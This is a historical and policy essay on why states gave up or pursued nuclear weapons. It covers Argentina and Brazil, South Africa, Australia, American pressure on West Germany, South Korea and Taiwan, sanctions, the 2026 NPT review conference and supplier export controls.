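Relations between Argentina and Brazil began to improve while both were under military rule. In 1979 the two governments settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná river, and in 1980 they signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. In 1987 Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, showed Brazil's president, José Sarney, the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, which Argentina had built in secret. Sarney invited Alfonsín to a sensitive Brazilian plant the next year.

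Their successors, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, turned these courtesies into binding rules. Collor publicly closed a shaft that the Brazilian military had dug for a nuclear test, and in November 1990 the two presidents renounced all nuclear explosives. In 1991 they set up a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The IAEA also inspects both countries. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

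Sagan prefers Solingen's explanation of why Argentina and Brazil stopped pursuing the bomb. Civilian governments that wanted foreign trade and credit took power, and they had little use for expensive nuclear programmes that the military and the atomic bureaucracy ran for their own benefit. A defender of the security model would say instead that the two countries eventually realised they had never been much of a threat to each other. Sagan replies that this can't explain the timing, since no great threat disappeared in the 1980s. Argentina had even lost a war to a nuclear power, Britain, in 1982, which should have made a bomb more tempting.

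Solingen's theory fits the later years better than the earlier ones. Menem and Collor were opening their economies when they accepted inspections. But the generals had signed the first agreement, and Alfonsín and Sarney were not great economic liberalisers. In the middle years, personal trust between the civilian presidents seems to have mattered at least as much.

Outside pressure had mixed effects. In 1978 the United States passed a law that barred nuclear exports to countries that refused full inspections. At first this gave Argentina and Brazil a shared grievance and a reason to develop the technology themselves. By 1990 their presidents wanted loans, advanced technology and good relations with Washington, so the restrictions were more likely to sway them. American pressure probably helped bring the two countries into the wider treaties, but it doesn't explain why they chose to inspect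 each other.

### Promises between neighbours

Argentina and Brazil had to solve a problem that many neighbours share. Each might prefer that neither had a bomb, yet build one for fear that the other would. A nuclear-weapon-free zone is meant to solve this for a whole region. Its members promise not to make, acquire, test or possess nuclear weapons, and usually not to let anyone else station them there. They accept inspections, and they ask the nuclear powers to promise in a separate protocol not to attack them with nuclear weapons.

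The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco created the first nuclear-weapon-free zone in a populated region, and all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined it. Other zones followed in the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia. Robichaud argues that by joining both the NPT and a zone, a state could convincingly signal to its neighbours that it was not seeking a bomb.

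A zone can do this only if the states that worry one another join. Argentina and Brazil signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco in 1967 but did not let it take full effect for themselves until 1994, three years after they began inspecting each other. The African treaty opened for signature in 1996, after South Africa had disarmed. Nobody has managed to create a zone in the Middle East or South Asia, where neighbours have the most to fear. So far the zones seem to have secured existing restraint more often than they have created it. That could still be valuable, because a later government would find it harder to change course without alarming its neighbours.

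### South Africa

In March 1993, President F.W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons and then given them up, and he gave security reasons for both decisions. He said the country had built them out of fear of Soviet expansion, especially after Cuban troops reached Angola in 1975. For giving them up, he cited the ceasefire in Angola, a 1988 deal that promised independence to neighbouring Namibia, and the end of the Cold War.

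Sagan doubts both parts of this account. The minister of mines authorized the supposedly peaceful research on explosives in 1971, and Prime Minister John Vorster approved several devices and a test site in 1974, before the Cubans arrived. The mining and nuclear industries had backed the project. Senior officials later said that nobody consulted the military about the design, and the first device was too big for an aircraft to deliver.

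The plan for using the weapons also looks like an afterthought. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, the government would reveal its bombs, and perhaps test one over the ocean, to frighten the United States into stepping in. Sagan notes that this might have made the Americans less willing to help.

De Klerk became president in September 1989 and at once asked for a report on dismantling the weapons. Sagan thinks domestic politics was critical, because the Berlin Wall did not fall until two months later. De Klerk was about to negotiate an end to white rule with Nelson Mandela's movement, the African National Congress (ANC). Technicians took the weapons apart in 1990 and 1991, before international inspectors could watch, and the government burned the plans and the records of its decisions before it told the public. Sagan calls this highly unusual and believes the government feared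 that the bombs would pass to the ANC, or perhaps that white extremists would seize them.

His point about the Berlin Wall is weaker than it looks, because the nearest threat was already fading. The Cubans had agreed to leave Angola in December 1988, nine months before de Klerk asked for his report. The two explanations are also compatible, since peace in the region had left the bombs with little purpose and the coming change of government made them a risk.

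Foreign pressure played a part too. South Africa was under sanctions, mostly over apartheid. The United States had cut off fuel for its power station and wanted it to join the NPT. De Klerk described the bomb as an obstacle to better foreign relations. But South Africa had been under pressure over its nuclear programme since 1977 and had built all six weapons anyway. The pressure seems to have worked only once South Africa had a government that wanted to end the country's isolation.

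### Australia

Australia is a useful case because historians can read many of its once-secret papers. In *Surprise Down Under*, Walsh (1997) used newly opened Australian and British files to show that parts of the Australian government tried for years to get nuclear weapons.

Australia first tried to buy nuclear weapons. The air minister, Athol Townley, proposed this in 1956, and that November a committee of senior defence officials recommended asking Britain for small ones. Like the Swedish officers, the officials expected such weapons to become normal equipment. Britain was more willing to sell them than the Australians realised, partly because it hoped to sell Australia the bombers as well.

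Prime Minister Robert Menzies was much less keen than his air force. In January 1958 he told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that he had "considerable personal doubts". When the air force kept lobbying London behind his back, he had his defence minister order it to stop. But in August he told a British minister that having some tactical nuclear weapons would be "inescapable". In 1961 his cabinet offered to support a ban on nuclear tests if Britain recognised an obligation to provide Australia with a nuclear capability "if ever necessary". Menzies dropped the matter after the Soviet Union resumed testing that September and the ban looked unlikely.

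Historians disagree about what Menzies wanted. Walsh argues that he was trying to acquire weapons. Hymans (2000), in *Isotopes and Identity*, argues that he was seeking a firmer promise of protection, since the weapons would probably have arrived only in a major war. Hymans also found that the cabinet made its 1961 request a week after the military chiefs warned that China might soon test a bomb. By 1963 the chiefs were less worried, and Australia signed a partial test ban without asking for anything in return.

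Even after China tested a bomb in October 1964, Australia didn't start a weapons programme. It sent troops to Vietnam, partly to keep the United States committed to the region, and agreed to host American military bases.

John Gorton, who became prime minister in January 1968, pushed hardest for an Australian bomb. He had told the Senate in 1957 that Australia should not rely entirely on its allies' bombs. His main partner was Philip Baxter, the head of the Australian Atomic Energy Commission. Officials estimated that a programme to make 30 bombs a year would cost 144 million Australian dollars and take no more than seven to ten years. In October 1969 Gorton announced a nuclear power station at Jervis Bay. Thirty years later he admitted to the *Sydney Morning Herald* that the plant had appealed partly because it "could make an atomic bomb" if the government later decided to build one.

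Gorton also resisted the NPT. The foreign ministry wanted to sign it, while Baxter and Gorton's principal secretary objected to foreign inspectors and to following the United States. In February 1970 Gorton gave way and announced that Australia would sign, but made clear that this was not a decision to ratify. His own party removed him in March 1971, and his successor, William McMahon, shelved the power station. Gough Whitlam's Labor government won the December 1972 election, ratified the treaty in January 1973 and cancelled the station.

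This sequence is hard to reconcile with a simple security model. Walsh notes that Australia's military made some of its most persistent attempts to get a bomb between 1956 and 1961, when the country was at its safest. Australia gave up the option after China had acquired nuclear weapons, while Britain was pulling its forces out of Asia and the United States was leaving Vietnam.

Walsh explains Australia's policy as a contest between government departments, with the military and the atomic energy commission on one side and the foreign ministry and treasury on the other. Hymans replies that the commission had no single view, since one of its own executives attacked Baxter's choice of reactor in a confidential memo. He thinks the leaders' ideas about Australia matter more. Menzies and Gorton both feared China, but Menzies thought Australia was too weak to stand alone, while Gorton thought it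 could. Whitlam was as nationalist as Gorton but did not see China as a mortal enemy.

Hymans's account predicts the policy changes well, and it isn't circular, because most of his evidence for Gorton's nationalism has nothing to do with the bomb. But it may oversimplify. Leah (2010) argues in *Three visions of the bomb* that Australia held several views of nuclear weapons at once. It has long hosted facilities that help the United States control its nuclear forces, and it has belonged to a nuclear-free zone since the 1980s.

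### Were these free choices?

The obvious objection to all these accounts is that leaders like to present forced choices as free ones. No prime minister wants to announce that a foreign power dictated the country's defence policy. Sagan similarly objects that the security model depends heavily on what leaders say about their own motives, because they have an interest in claiming that they served the nation.

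Australia's public statements alone would mislead a historian. In early April 1968 Gorton told the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that he objected to giving up the nuclear option for 25 years. Rusk reported that Gorton "sounded almost like DeGaulle", according to the National Security Archive. On 23 April, however, the government told the press that it supported a treaty in principle, provided the treaty was fully effective and came with satisfactory guarantees against nuclear attack (PM Transcripts, *Attitude to Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 1968).

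Secret papers are better evidence, because officials wrote them to persuade colleagues rather than the public. A 1968 note to the foreign minister argued that Australia could not protect itself with a bomb. It would need intercontinental missiles and enough weapons to hit back after a nuclear attack, and its few large cities would be easy targets. These arguments did not depend on whether the United States cared what Australia did.

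But the officials did often think about the United States. One of them, Booker, warned that Washington would expect Australia to sign the treaty and that international pressure would be considerable (Booker, in *Minute from Booker to Anderson*). He presumed that the only reason to refuse would be a decision to keep open the option of a bomb. In 1968 another official, Pritchett, wanted Australia to tell Washington that Australia's support for the treaty rested on their alliance (Pritchett (1968), in *Minute from Pritchett to Plimsoll*).

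Whether this pressure made Gorton sign is still disputed. A note accompanying the National Archives of Australia's *Cablegram regarding declaration non use nuclear weapons* says that his government apparently gave in to the pressure. Hymans disagrees, because he found that President Nixon did not press Australia hard, even though McMahon, then the foreign minister, privately asked him to. Walsh suggests two other reasons, without claiming to prove either. The first is that Japan and West Germany had just signed, which left Australia isolated. The second is that a state that signed before the treaty came into force was not bound by it until it ratified, so Gorton could sign and keep his options open.

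The influence also ran in both directions. *From Ambivalence to Influence*, a study of Australia's part in the negotiations, finds that American expectations forced the Australian government to work out a coherent nuclear policy, and that Australia also demanded and received concessions. Washington explained how it read the treaty and shared that reading with its other allies.

American pressure probably had more to do with the signature than with the ratification. Signing committed Gorton to very little, while ratifying closed off the option of building a bomb. The party that ratified the treaty had promised to do so while in opposition, and it was willing to quarrel with Washington over Vietnam.

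The documents can't fully separate free choices from forced ones, because a powerful ally may be able to influence a government without threatening it. Australian diplomats opposed a bomb partly because they feared it would weaken their alliance with the United States. They reached that view themselves, but it depended on American protection and on what they thought the Americans would do. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* argues more broadly that domestic politics and norms influence nuclear decisions, but that security considerations influence both.

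The four cases still count against the idea that foreign pressure alone kept the number of nuclear states low. Sweden had no formal ally to lose, Argentina and Brazil inspected each other, which was more than anyone had forced them to do, and South Africa defied the pressure for more than a decade. But none of them depended on American troops for survival as West Germany, Taiwan and South Korea did.

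## Did the great powers stop other states from building the bomb?

West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan each faced a hostile communist neighbour, relied on the United States for protection, and took steps towards a bomb. None of them has one today, and many American scholars give Washington most of the credit.

### A third aim of American strategy

Histories of American foreign policy after 1945 mostly focus on two aims, containing the Soviet Union and promoting open markets and liberal government. Gavin (2015) argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* that controlling the spread of nuclear weapons was a third main aim. The United States tried to slow, halt or reverse other states' nuclear programmes. Where that failed, it tried to limit the consequences, for example by persuading a new nuclear state not to test.

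Gavin, a historian, thinks the motive was mostly self-interest. The United States wanted to protect itself from nuclear attack and to stay free to use its armed forces around the world, which is harder when the other side has a bomb. It therefore pressed friends as well as enemies. Its main tools were:

- security guarantees, which are promises to defend an ally, often backed by American troops and sometimes by nuclear weapons on the ally's soil
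- threats to withdraw that protection
- sanctions, along with offers of arms, trade or reactor fuel for states that held back
- treaties and norms, above all the NPT
- sabotage and military attack, or the threat of it

Some of these tools work against each other. In *The End of Inhibition?*, Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) point out that an alliance may calm an ally but frighten that ally's enemy into wanting a bomb. Selling a country reactors gives the seller some influence over its nuclear programme, but it also trains the country's engineers.

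Guarantees also required many American weapons. In a later article, *Rethinking the Bomb*, Gavin observes that the United States was in almost no danger of invasion and could have deterred an attack on itself with a fairly small arsenal. It built a far larger one partly to convince distant allies that it would fight a nuclear war for them, so that they would not want their own bombs. If he is right, preventing horizontal proliferation required some American vertical proliferation.

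The breadth of Gavin's list is also a weakness. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of reviews of his article and related work, the political scientist Julia Macdonald wonders what the list would exclude. If alliances, reactor sales and the stationing of nuclear weapons abroad all count as inhibition, a historian can find inhibition almost anywhere.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti objects in the same forum that American policy was less consistent than Gavin suggests. In the late 1950s the United States gave its NATO allies a share in handling its nuclear weapons, and by 1960 a congressional committee found that American control over some of those weapons had become dangerously weak. Nuti thinks Washington changed course and made non-proliferation a priority mainly because it wanted to avoid a nuclear war with Moscow. Once the Soviet Union could strike American cities,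 an ally that could start a nuclear war was a danger to the United States itself.

### Why Moscow wanted the same thing

The Soviet Union had helped China towards a bomb and regretted it. The United States had similar but milder trouble with France, which tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that both superpowers learned from these experiences that nuclear weapons make allies harder to manage.

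Coe explains in Saunders, Coe and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-9* (2019) why neither superpower could arm only its own friends, even if it might have preferred to. If the United States had let its allies have the bomb, the Soviet Union would have done the same for its own. Kennedy worried, for instance, that Israel's reactor would lead Egypt to ask Moscow for a bomb. Neither superpower would have gained much over the other, and both would have lost influence over their allies. Both were better off if they stopped everyone, but each had to believe that the other was doing its part.

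The two superpowers could not have policed the whole world. In Coe and Vaynman's model, it was practical for them to coerce a few states only because most others complied willingly, preferring a world with few nuclear states to one with many. But those willing states needed some confidence that somebody would stop their neighbours from building the bomb. If the model is right, national restraint and great-power pressure depended on each other, so they should not be treated as rival explanations.

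Hunt finds in *The Nuclear Club* that Soviet officials negotiating the NPT mainly wanted to restrain Germany, which had invaded their country in 1941, and to isolate China. They objected most to the Multilateral Force, an American plan for a fleet of ships with nuclear missiles and crews from several NATO countries. Moscow feared that the fleet would give West Germans a say in firing the missiles. Washington let the plan lapse, and in return Moscow accepted that the United States could keep its own nuclear weapons on allied territory. In August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts of the treaty.

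Smaller states had their own reasons to agree to the treaty. Most had no prospect of making fissile material, and Hunt argues that they wanted the superpowers to restrain more powerful neighbours. More ambitious states noticed how much room the treaty left for enrichment and reprocessing. India was not satisfied, and its delegate said in 1967 that it could tolerate "a nuclear weapons apartheid" but not one in peaceful development.

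The Soviet Union had less trouble than the United States with European allies considering the bomb. In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) counts five of fourteen NATO allies that had at least considered getting nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only one of seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance in eastern Europe. Moscow kept troops in several of these countries and kept control of the warheads it stationed there. It also sold them power reactors and fuel, but generally took back the spent fuel, which left them little to reprocess for plutonium. Romania was the one member that had considered getting nuclear weapons. It had persuaded Soviet troops to leave in 1958 and later bought power reactors from Canada.

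Moscow also acted outside its alliance. In 1977 it alerted Washington to South Africa's test site, and in 1985 it got North Korea to join the NPT by promising it power reactors.

### West Germany

In 1954, the year before West Germany joined NATO, its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, promised not to make nuclear weapons on German soil. The promise did not rule out making them elsewhere with a partner or getting them from an ally. In 1956 American newspapers reported a Pentagon plan to cut the armed forces by hundreds of thousands and rely more on nuclear weapons. Adenauer took this as a sign that the Americans might leave. Over the next two years his government made a secret deal with France and Italy to develop nuclear weapons together, but de Gaulle ended it soon after he returned to power in 1958.

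At the time, the United States had hundreds of thousands of troops in West Germany and a treaty obligation to defend it. It also kept nuclear weapons there and gave West German soldiers physical access to some of them. Miller (2016) points out in *Article Review 50* that if guarantees worked by reassurance alone, they should have worked in West Germany. The country was not unusual, since twelve of the 27 states under American protection during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons.

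Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, uses West Germany's history from 1954 to 1969 to explain how a great power can keep an ally from building the bomb. An ally in danger can never be sure that future American presidents will keep today's promises, so it has a reason to want both American protection and its own bomb. To stop it, the protector has to threaten to withdraw its protection if the ally continues, and promise to maintain it if the ally stops trying to build a bomb. The threat works only on an ally that can't defend itself alone.

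The United States made such a threat in 1963. That January Adenauer and de Gaulle signed a treaty of friendship, and American officials feared that it might lead to a Franco-German bloc with its own nuclear weapons. They warned West German leaders not to count on American troops if West Germany sided with de Gaulle against NATO. The West German parliament ratified the treaty only after adding a preamble that affirmed the alliance with the United States. West Germany signed the partial nuclear test ban in August, and Adenauer left office in October.

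Despite the threat, West Germany became interested in other options again when President Johnson gave up the Multilateral Force, which would have given it a part in NATO's nuclear forces. Troops and consultation were apparently not enough to reassure an ally, so Miller asks what would be. Several West German politicians were furious about the NPT. Adenauer, by then retired, compared it to the Morgenthau Plan, a wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry. West Germany finally signed in November 1969, a month after Willy Brandt became chancellor, and ratified the treaty in 1975.

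Brandt's Social Democrats had been friendlier to the treaty than Adenauer's party, so a change of government mattered here, as it did in Australia. Lanoszka has a more basic doubt about Gerzhoy's argument. If allies want a bomb because they fear abandonment, threatening to abandon them should make them want it more. Gerzhoy answers that the threat comes with a promise, but an ally has to believe that promise from a government that has just threatened to leave. American pressure probably closed off the French route in 1963, but it is less clear that it decided whether West Germany signed the treaty six years later. West Germany also kept its right to enrich and reprocess.

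### South Korea

In July 1970 the United States told South Korea it would withdraw some of its troops, and an infantry division left the next year. South Korea's military ruler, Park Chung Hee, began a secret weapons programme and tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France and a reactor from Canada.

American officials began watching more closely for such purchases after India's test in 1974. They pressed France and Canada not to sell, held up a loan for one of South Korea's power reactors and warned Park's government that it was risking its whole relationship with the United States. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 and gave up the French plant early in 1976. That May the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, repeated the warning to his South Korean counterpart.

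Jimmy Carter then became president after campaigning on a promise to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea. In mid-1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States could prevent a Korean bomb by offering South Korea the same nuclear protection as Japan. South Korea already had that protection, and American nuclear weapons were on its soil. Lanoszka writes that the ambassador complained to Washington about senior officials' ignorance, and takes the episode as evidence that allies judge a guarantee mainly by the troops they can see.

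Carter suspended the withdrawal in 1979, and Park was assassinated by his intelligence chief that October. The next ruler, Chun Doo-hwan, who had seized power in a coup, badly wanted American recognition and wound the programme down by 1981. Even so, South Korean scientists separated a few milligrams of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 without telling the IAEA. The government disclosed this in 2004 and said it had not known about the enrichment.

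South Korea is often the main example of successful American pressure. Lanoszka thinks it was easy to pressure because its programme was at an early stage and depended on foreign suppliers. Washington had also done much to cause the problem, since South Korean interest in a bomb rose each time the Americans planned to withdraw troops.

### Taiwan

Taiwan's government began planning a weapons programme after China's test in 1964. It bought a research reactor from Canada, of the same type that produced the plutonium for India's first test, and started building a small reprocessing laboratory. In September 1976, under American pressure, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised to stop all reprocessing work. Inspectors still found things that worried them, and in 1977 the United States demanded that Taiwan dismantle the laboratory and shut the reactor down for a time. Taiwan depended on the United States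 for weapons and for fuel for its new nuclear power stations, and it complied.

Ten years later Taiwan was secretly building another reprocessing installation. The United States learned of it from Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy head of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, who was working for the CIA. He fled to the United States in January 1988. Chiang, by then president, died the same month. The Americans at once demanded that his successor close the reactor for good, and Taiwan did so.

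By 1988 the United States had no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan, because it had ended the alliance when it recognised the government in Beijing. It could not threaten to withdraw a formal guarantee, but it could stop selling arms and fuel. This fits Lanoszka's view that once an ally has started work on a bomb, using its economic and technological dependence is more effective than making threats about the alliance.

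South Korea and Taiwan both resumed forbidden work after giving in to American pressure, so a single threat was not enough. American officials had to keep watching for years, and in Taiwan they were lucky to have a spy near the top of the programme.

### The states that never started

Sanctions have a poor record against states that are already building a bomb. Pakistan and North Korea both went ahead despite them. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this record is misleading because the states most afraid of sanctions never begin.

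In the late 1970s Congress passed several laws that required the United States to cut off aid or nuclear trade to states that took certain steps towards a bomb. After that, a sensible government would consider the likely punishment before starting a programme. A state that traded heavily with the United States or relied on it for defence would probably stay out because it had a lot to lose, while a state with few American ties might go ahead. The United States would then impose sanctions on the states that sanctions were least likely to hurt.

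Miller tested this using a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and his own list of American sanctions against nuclear programmes. He found that from the late 1970s, states that depended on the United States were less likely to pursue the bomb, and only isolated, inward-looking governments did so. Nearly a dozen states began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have begun since, according to Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller says that a threat of sanctions can also stop an existing programme if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk. This seems to have happened in Taiwan in the 1970s.

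The effect of threatening sanctions is hard to measure because a threat that works perfectly is never carried out. A government that dropped the idea of a bomb for fear of sanctions looks the same in the data as one that never wanted a bomb. Miller's best evidence is therefore the timing. If dependence on the United States made states less likely to seek a bomb only after the threat became credible, the threat was probably part of the reason.

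But Macdonald notes in Saunders and colleagues' roundtable on Miller's later book that supplier countries were also tightening their export rules in the mid-1970s, which makes the effect of sanctions hard to isolate. The NPT was gaining members at about the same time. And the states that depend most on American trade are largely the outward-looking economies that Solingen would expect to avoid the bomb anyway. The United States also pressured South Korea and Taiwan quietly, to avoid alarming China and Japan, so Lanoszka questions how many other governments could have learned from their example.

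Documents in which officials discussed the risk of sanctions and then decided not to start a weapons programme would be stronger evidence, but they are probably scarce. Miller's argument is plausible, and the roundtable reviewers mostly accept it, but it is much less certain how many programmes the threat of sanctions prevented.

### The bombs that Washington accepted

The United States was stricter with some states than with others. Kennedy pressed Israel hard to admit American inspectors to Dimona, and they visited several times without finding the underground reprocessing plant. In 1968 some American officials wanted to sell Israel F-4 fighter jets only if it signed the NPT, but Johnson sold the jets without that condition. In September 1969 President Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an unwritten understanding that Israel would not test or announce a bomb and the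 United States would stop pressing it to sign the treaty.

American policy towards Pakistan followed the war in Afghanistan. In April 1979 the United States cut off aid because of Pakistan's enrichment programme. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Washington needed Pakistan's help. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said the United States still objected to the nuclear programme but "we will now set that aside for the time being", as the historian Hal Brands recalls in Maddux and Macdonald's forum. Congress waived the sanctions in 1981. From 1985 a new law allowed aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and Bush did so until Bush stopped in 1990, after the Soviet troops had left.

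Miller and his co-author Or Rabinowitz defend the American record in both cases, arguing that Washington never gave up its goal and kept pressing the two states not to test or display their weapons. Israel has still not openly tested, and Pakistan waited until 1998. Macdonald accepts that the United States did more than people usually think, but suspects it would have been tougher on less useful countries. Nuti argues more bluntly that when the aims really conflicted during the Cold War, "the overall strategic priority clearly trumped the non-proliferation one."

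India got the most generous treatment. The United States imposed sanctions after India's 1998 nuclear tests but lifted most of them within about three years. In 2005 President George W. Bush offered India civil nuclear trade, partly because he wanted a strong India as a counterweight to China. In 2008 the main supplier countries, at American urging, exempted India from their rule against nuclear sales to states that do not accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. India placed more of its civilian reactors under inspection and kept its weapons. This showed other governments that a large enough country could build a bomb and eventually regain much of the trade it had lost.

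North Korea is a different kind of failure, because the United States did not want to tolerate its bomb. Negotiation, sanctions and threats all failed to stop it for long. North Korea had almost no trade with the United States to lose, and China, its ally and main trading partner, did not want the government to collapse. The political scientist Vipin Narang, whom Anderson and colleagues quote, calls building a bomb under a powerful patron's protection "sheltered pursuit". American pressure has generally worked better on friends than on the states the United States fears most.

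### The strain in 2026

That pressure depended on American strength and on some cooperation from the other great powers, and both have weakened. Anderson and colleagues cite a common index of the resources a state needs for a conventional war. The American share of the world total was consistently above 20 percent in the 1960s, when Washington was pressing West Germany, but only 13 percent in 2016. China's share rose from 11 percent in 1989 to 23 percent in 2016. A state under American sanctions can now turn to China. By 2022, for example, Iran was selling China more oil than in 2017, before the United States reimposed sanctions.

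The three scholars also blame political division in the United States. A state that gives up a bomb in return for an American promise needs to believe that the next president will keep that promise, and the American withdrawal from the Iran deal in 2018 made this harder. Miller (2019) recommended making sanctions relief prompt and meaningful once a state agrees to a bargain, because sanctions are of little use if the state expects them to continue whatever it does.

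The failed NPT review conference of May 2026 showed how far cooperation among the great powers has declined. In 1985, at a bad time in the Cold War and four years after Israel bombed Iraq's reactor, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to get an agreed document (Chatham House, *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*, 2026). In 2026, the disputed paragraph said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." The United States insisted on keeping those words. Iran rejected them and objected that the drafters had dropped a passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). On 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to submit the draft for adoption. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural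 agreement on improving future reviews.

Diplomats made a smaller but perhaps more telling change to the draft when they removed a paragraph about North Korea's nuclear weapons, apparently because Russia objected. Moscow had helped bring North Korea into the NPT in 1985 and was now protecting the country from criticism for building a bomb. The five nuclear-weapon states could still work together when it suited them. Flatoff and Kimball report that they jointly weakened the language on disarmament.

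The failed conference is not a sign that many states are about to build bombs, because the treaty's rules remain in force without an agreed document and the parties plan to meet again in 2031. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that the United States, Russia and China still share an interest in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but that shared interest did not produce an agreement in May.

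In South Korea the doubts are about the American guarantee itself. In April 2023 the United States promised closer consultation on nuclear planning and more frequent visits by its nuclear forces, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build a bomb. Anderson and colleagues think this shows Washington having to offer more for the same restraint. In November 2025 the United States went further, saying it would support a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, the kind of technology it had fought to keep from Park.

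In August 2026 President Trump suddenly ordered a large cut in joint military exercises with South Korea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 9/1/26* (2026) reports that in a Gallup Korea poll later that month, 65 percent of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons and 30 percent were opposed. Earlier polls had also found majorities in favour, about 60 percent in 2017 and more than 76 percent in 2023. Support tends to fall when pollsters mention sanctions or the loss of the US alliance, which a South Korean government would have to consider.

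The United States has also become less strict about whom it helps. In late August 2026 the Trump administration sent Congress a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that could let the kingdom enrich uranium for its own reactors. The United Arab Emirates promised in 2009 not to enrich in return for American cooperation. A *New York Times* columnist quoted by the Carnegie Endowment expects the Emirates, Egypt and Turkey to ask for the same terms as the Saudis. The Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that his country would get a bomb if Iran did, so an enrichment plant there would worry many people even under safeguards.

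Washington has less leverage in such negotiations than it once had. The United States supplied only four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun between 2000 and the early 2020s, while Russia and China supplied 19. If Washington refuses Saudi Arabia, the Saudis may buy from a country that asks for less. But even under safeguards, an enrichment plant would make Saudi Arabia a latent nuclear power.

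In *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, Brewer, Goldenberg and Rodgers expect declining American influence to increase the pressure on states to seek a bomb, or at least to hedge, while making it harder for Washington to stop them. West Germany and South Korea gave in to American pressure partly because they needed American protection. An ally that no longer trusts that protection has more reason to want a bomb and less to lose if the Americans threaten to withdraw it.

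## Did controls on materials and technology slow the spread?

Besides pressuring governments that wanted a bomb, the United States and other suppliers tried to control who could get the knowledge, equipment and materials to build one. They moved from secrecy to generous sharing in the 1950s, then partly reversed that change in the 1970s.

### From secrecy to Atoms for Peace

The wartime bomb project was so secret that most of its workers did not know what they were making. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which shut out Britain, kept much of this secrecy in peacetime. It barred the American government from sharing almost any nuclear information with other countries, including about civil uses.

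Secrecy could not last, partly because civil and military work overlapped so much. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, an official American study of 1946, found that bombs and civil nuclear energy needed "the same industry and same technology", as Miller recalls. The United States proposed putting the most dangerous work under international control, but the plan failed as the Cold War set in.

Secrecy also delayed the spread less than Washington expected. Asterisk describes a 1949 American intelligence report that gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one within months of the report. Britain followed in 1952, and several other countries were starting to build their own reactors.

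In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations that the United States wanted to share the peaceful uses of the atom. Congress loosened the law the next year, and the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries under a programme called Atoms for Peace. The Soviet Union made similar offers to friendly countries. At a UN conference in Geneva in 1955, scientists from several countries published research that had been secret, including some on reprocessing.

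American officials argued in a 1957 government paper, quoted by Miller, that American leadership in civil nuclear technology would make other countries readier to accept safeguards. The United States also wanted customers. Kerr and Nikitin (2014), in *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries*, list both promoting the country's nuclear industry and preventing proliferation among the goals of American nuclear cooperation agreements. The two goals can conflict, since a seller that asks for strict conditions may lose the sale.

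American policy was to share reactors widely but withhold centrifuges, which are used to enrich uranium. The State Department judged that Brazil's access to centrifuges was "contrary to U.S. interests", and in 1960 Washington began to treat the technology as a serious proliferation risk, according to the National Security Archive.

### The suppliers' rules

After India described its 1974 test as a peaceful explosion, the exporting countries wanted to leave buyers less room for that kind of interpretation.

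The NPT's export rule covers equipment specially designed for making fissile material, but the treaty doesn't say what that equipment is. A committee of exporting countries began working on a list in 1971 and published it in September 1974. People call it the trigger list because the sale of anything on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards. It includes reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and their main components.

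France, a major exporter, had not joined the NPT and was not on the committee. In 1975 it began meeting privately in London with the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, West Germany, Canada and Japan. These meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments.

Under the group's guidelines, a government should approve a sale only if the buyer promises not to use the goods for a nuclear explosive, accepts safeguards on them, protects them from theft and agrees not to pass them on without permission. Governments should show particular restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, but the guidelines do not ban these sales.

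In 1992, after inspectors had seen how much equipment Iraq had bought from Western companies, the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a second list, of goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. It also tightened its main condition for selling items on the trigger list, requiring non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, including any they had made themselves. The United States had required this of its own customers since 1978.

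All these guidelines are voluntary. Each government puts them into its own export laws and decides which licences to grant, and the group can't punish a member that ignores them. Russia sold India reactor fuel in 2001 over the objections of most other members. China joined in 2004 and later built more power reactors in Pakistan, which does not accept full safeguards. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, whose nuclear test had prompted the group's creation.

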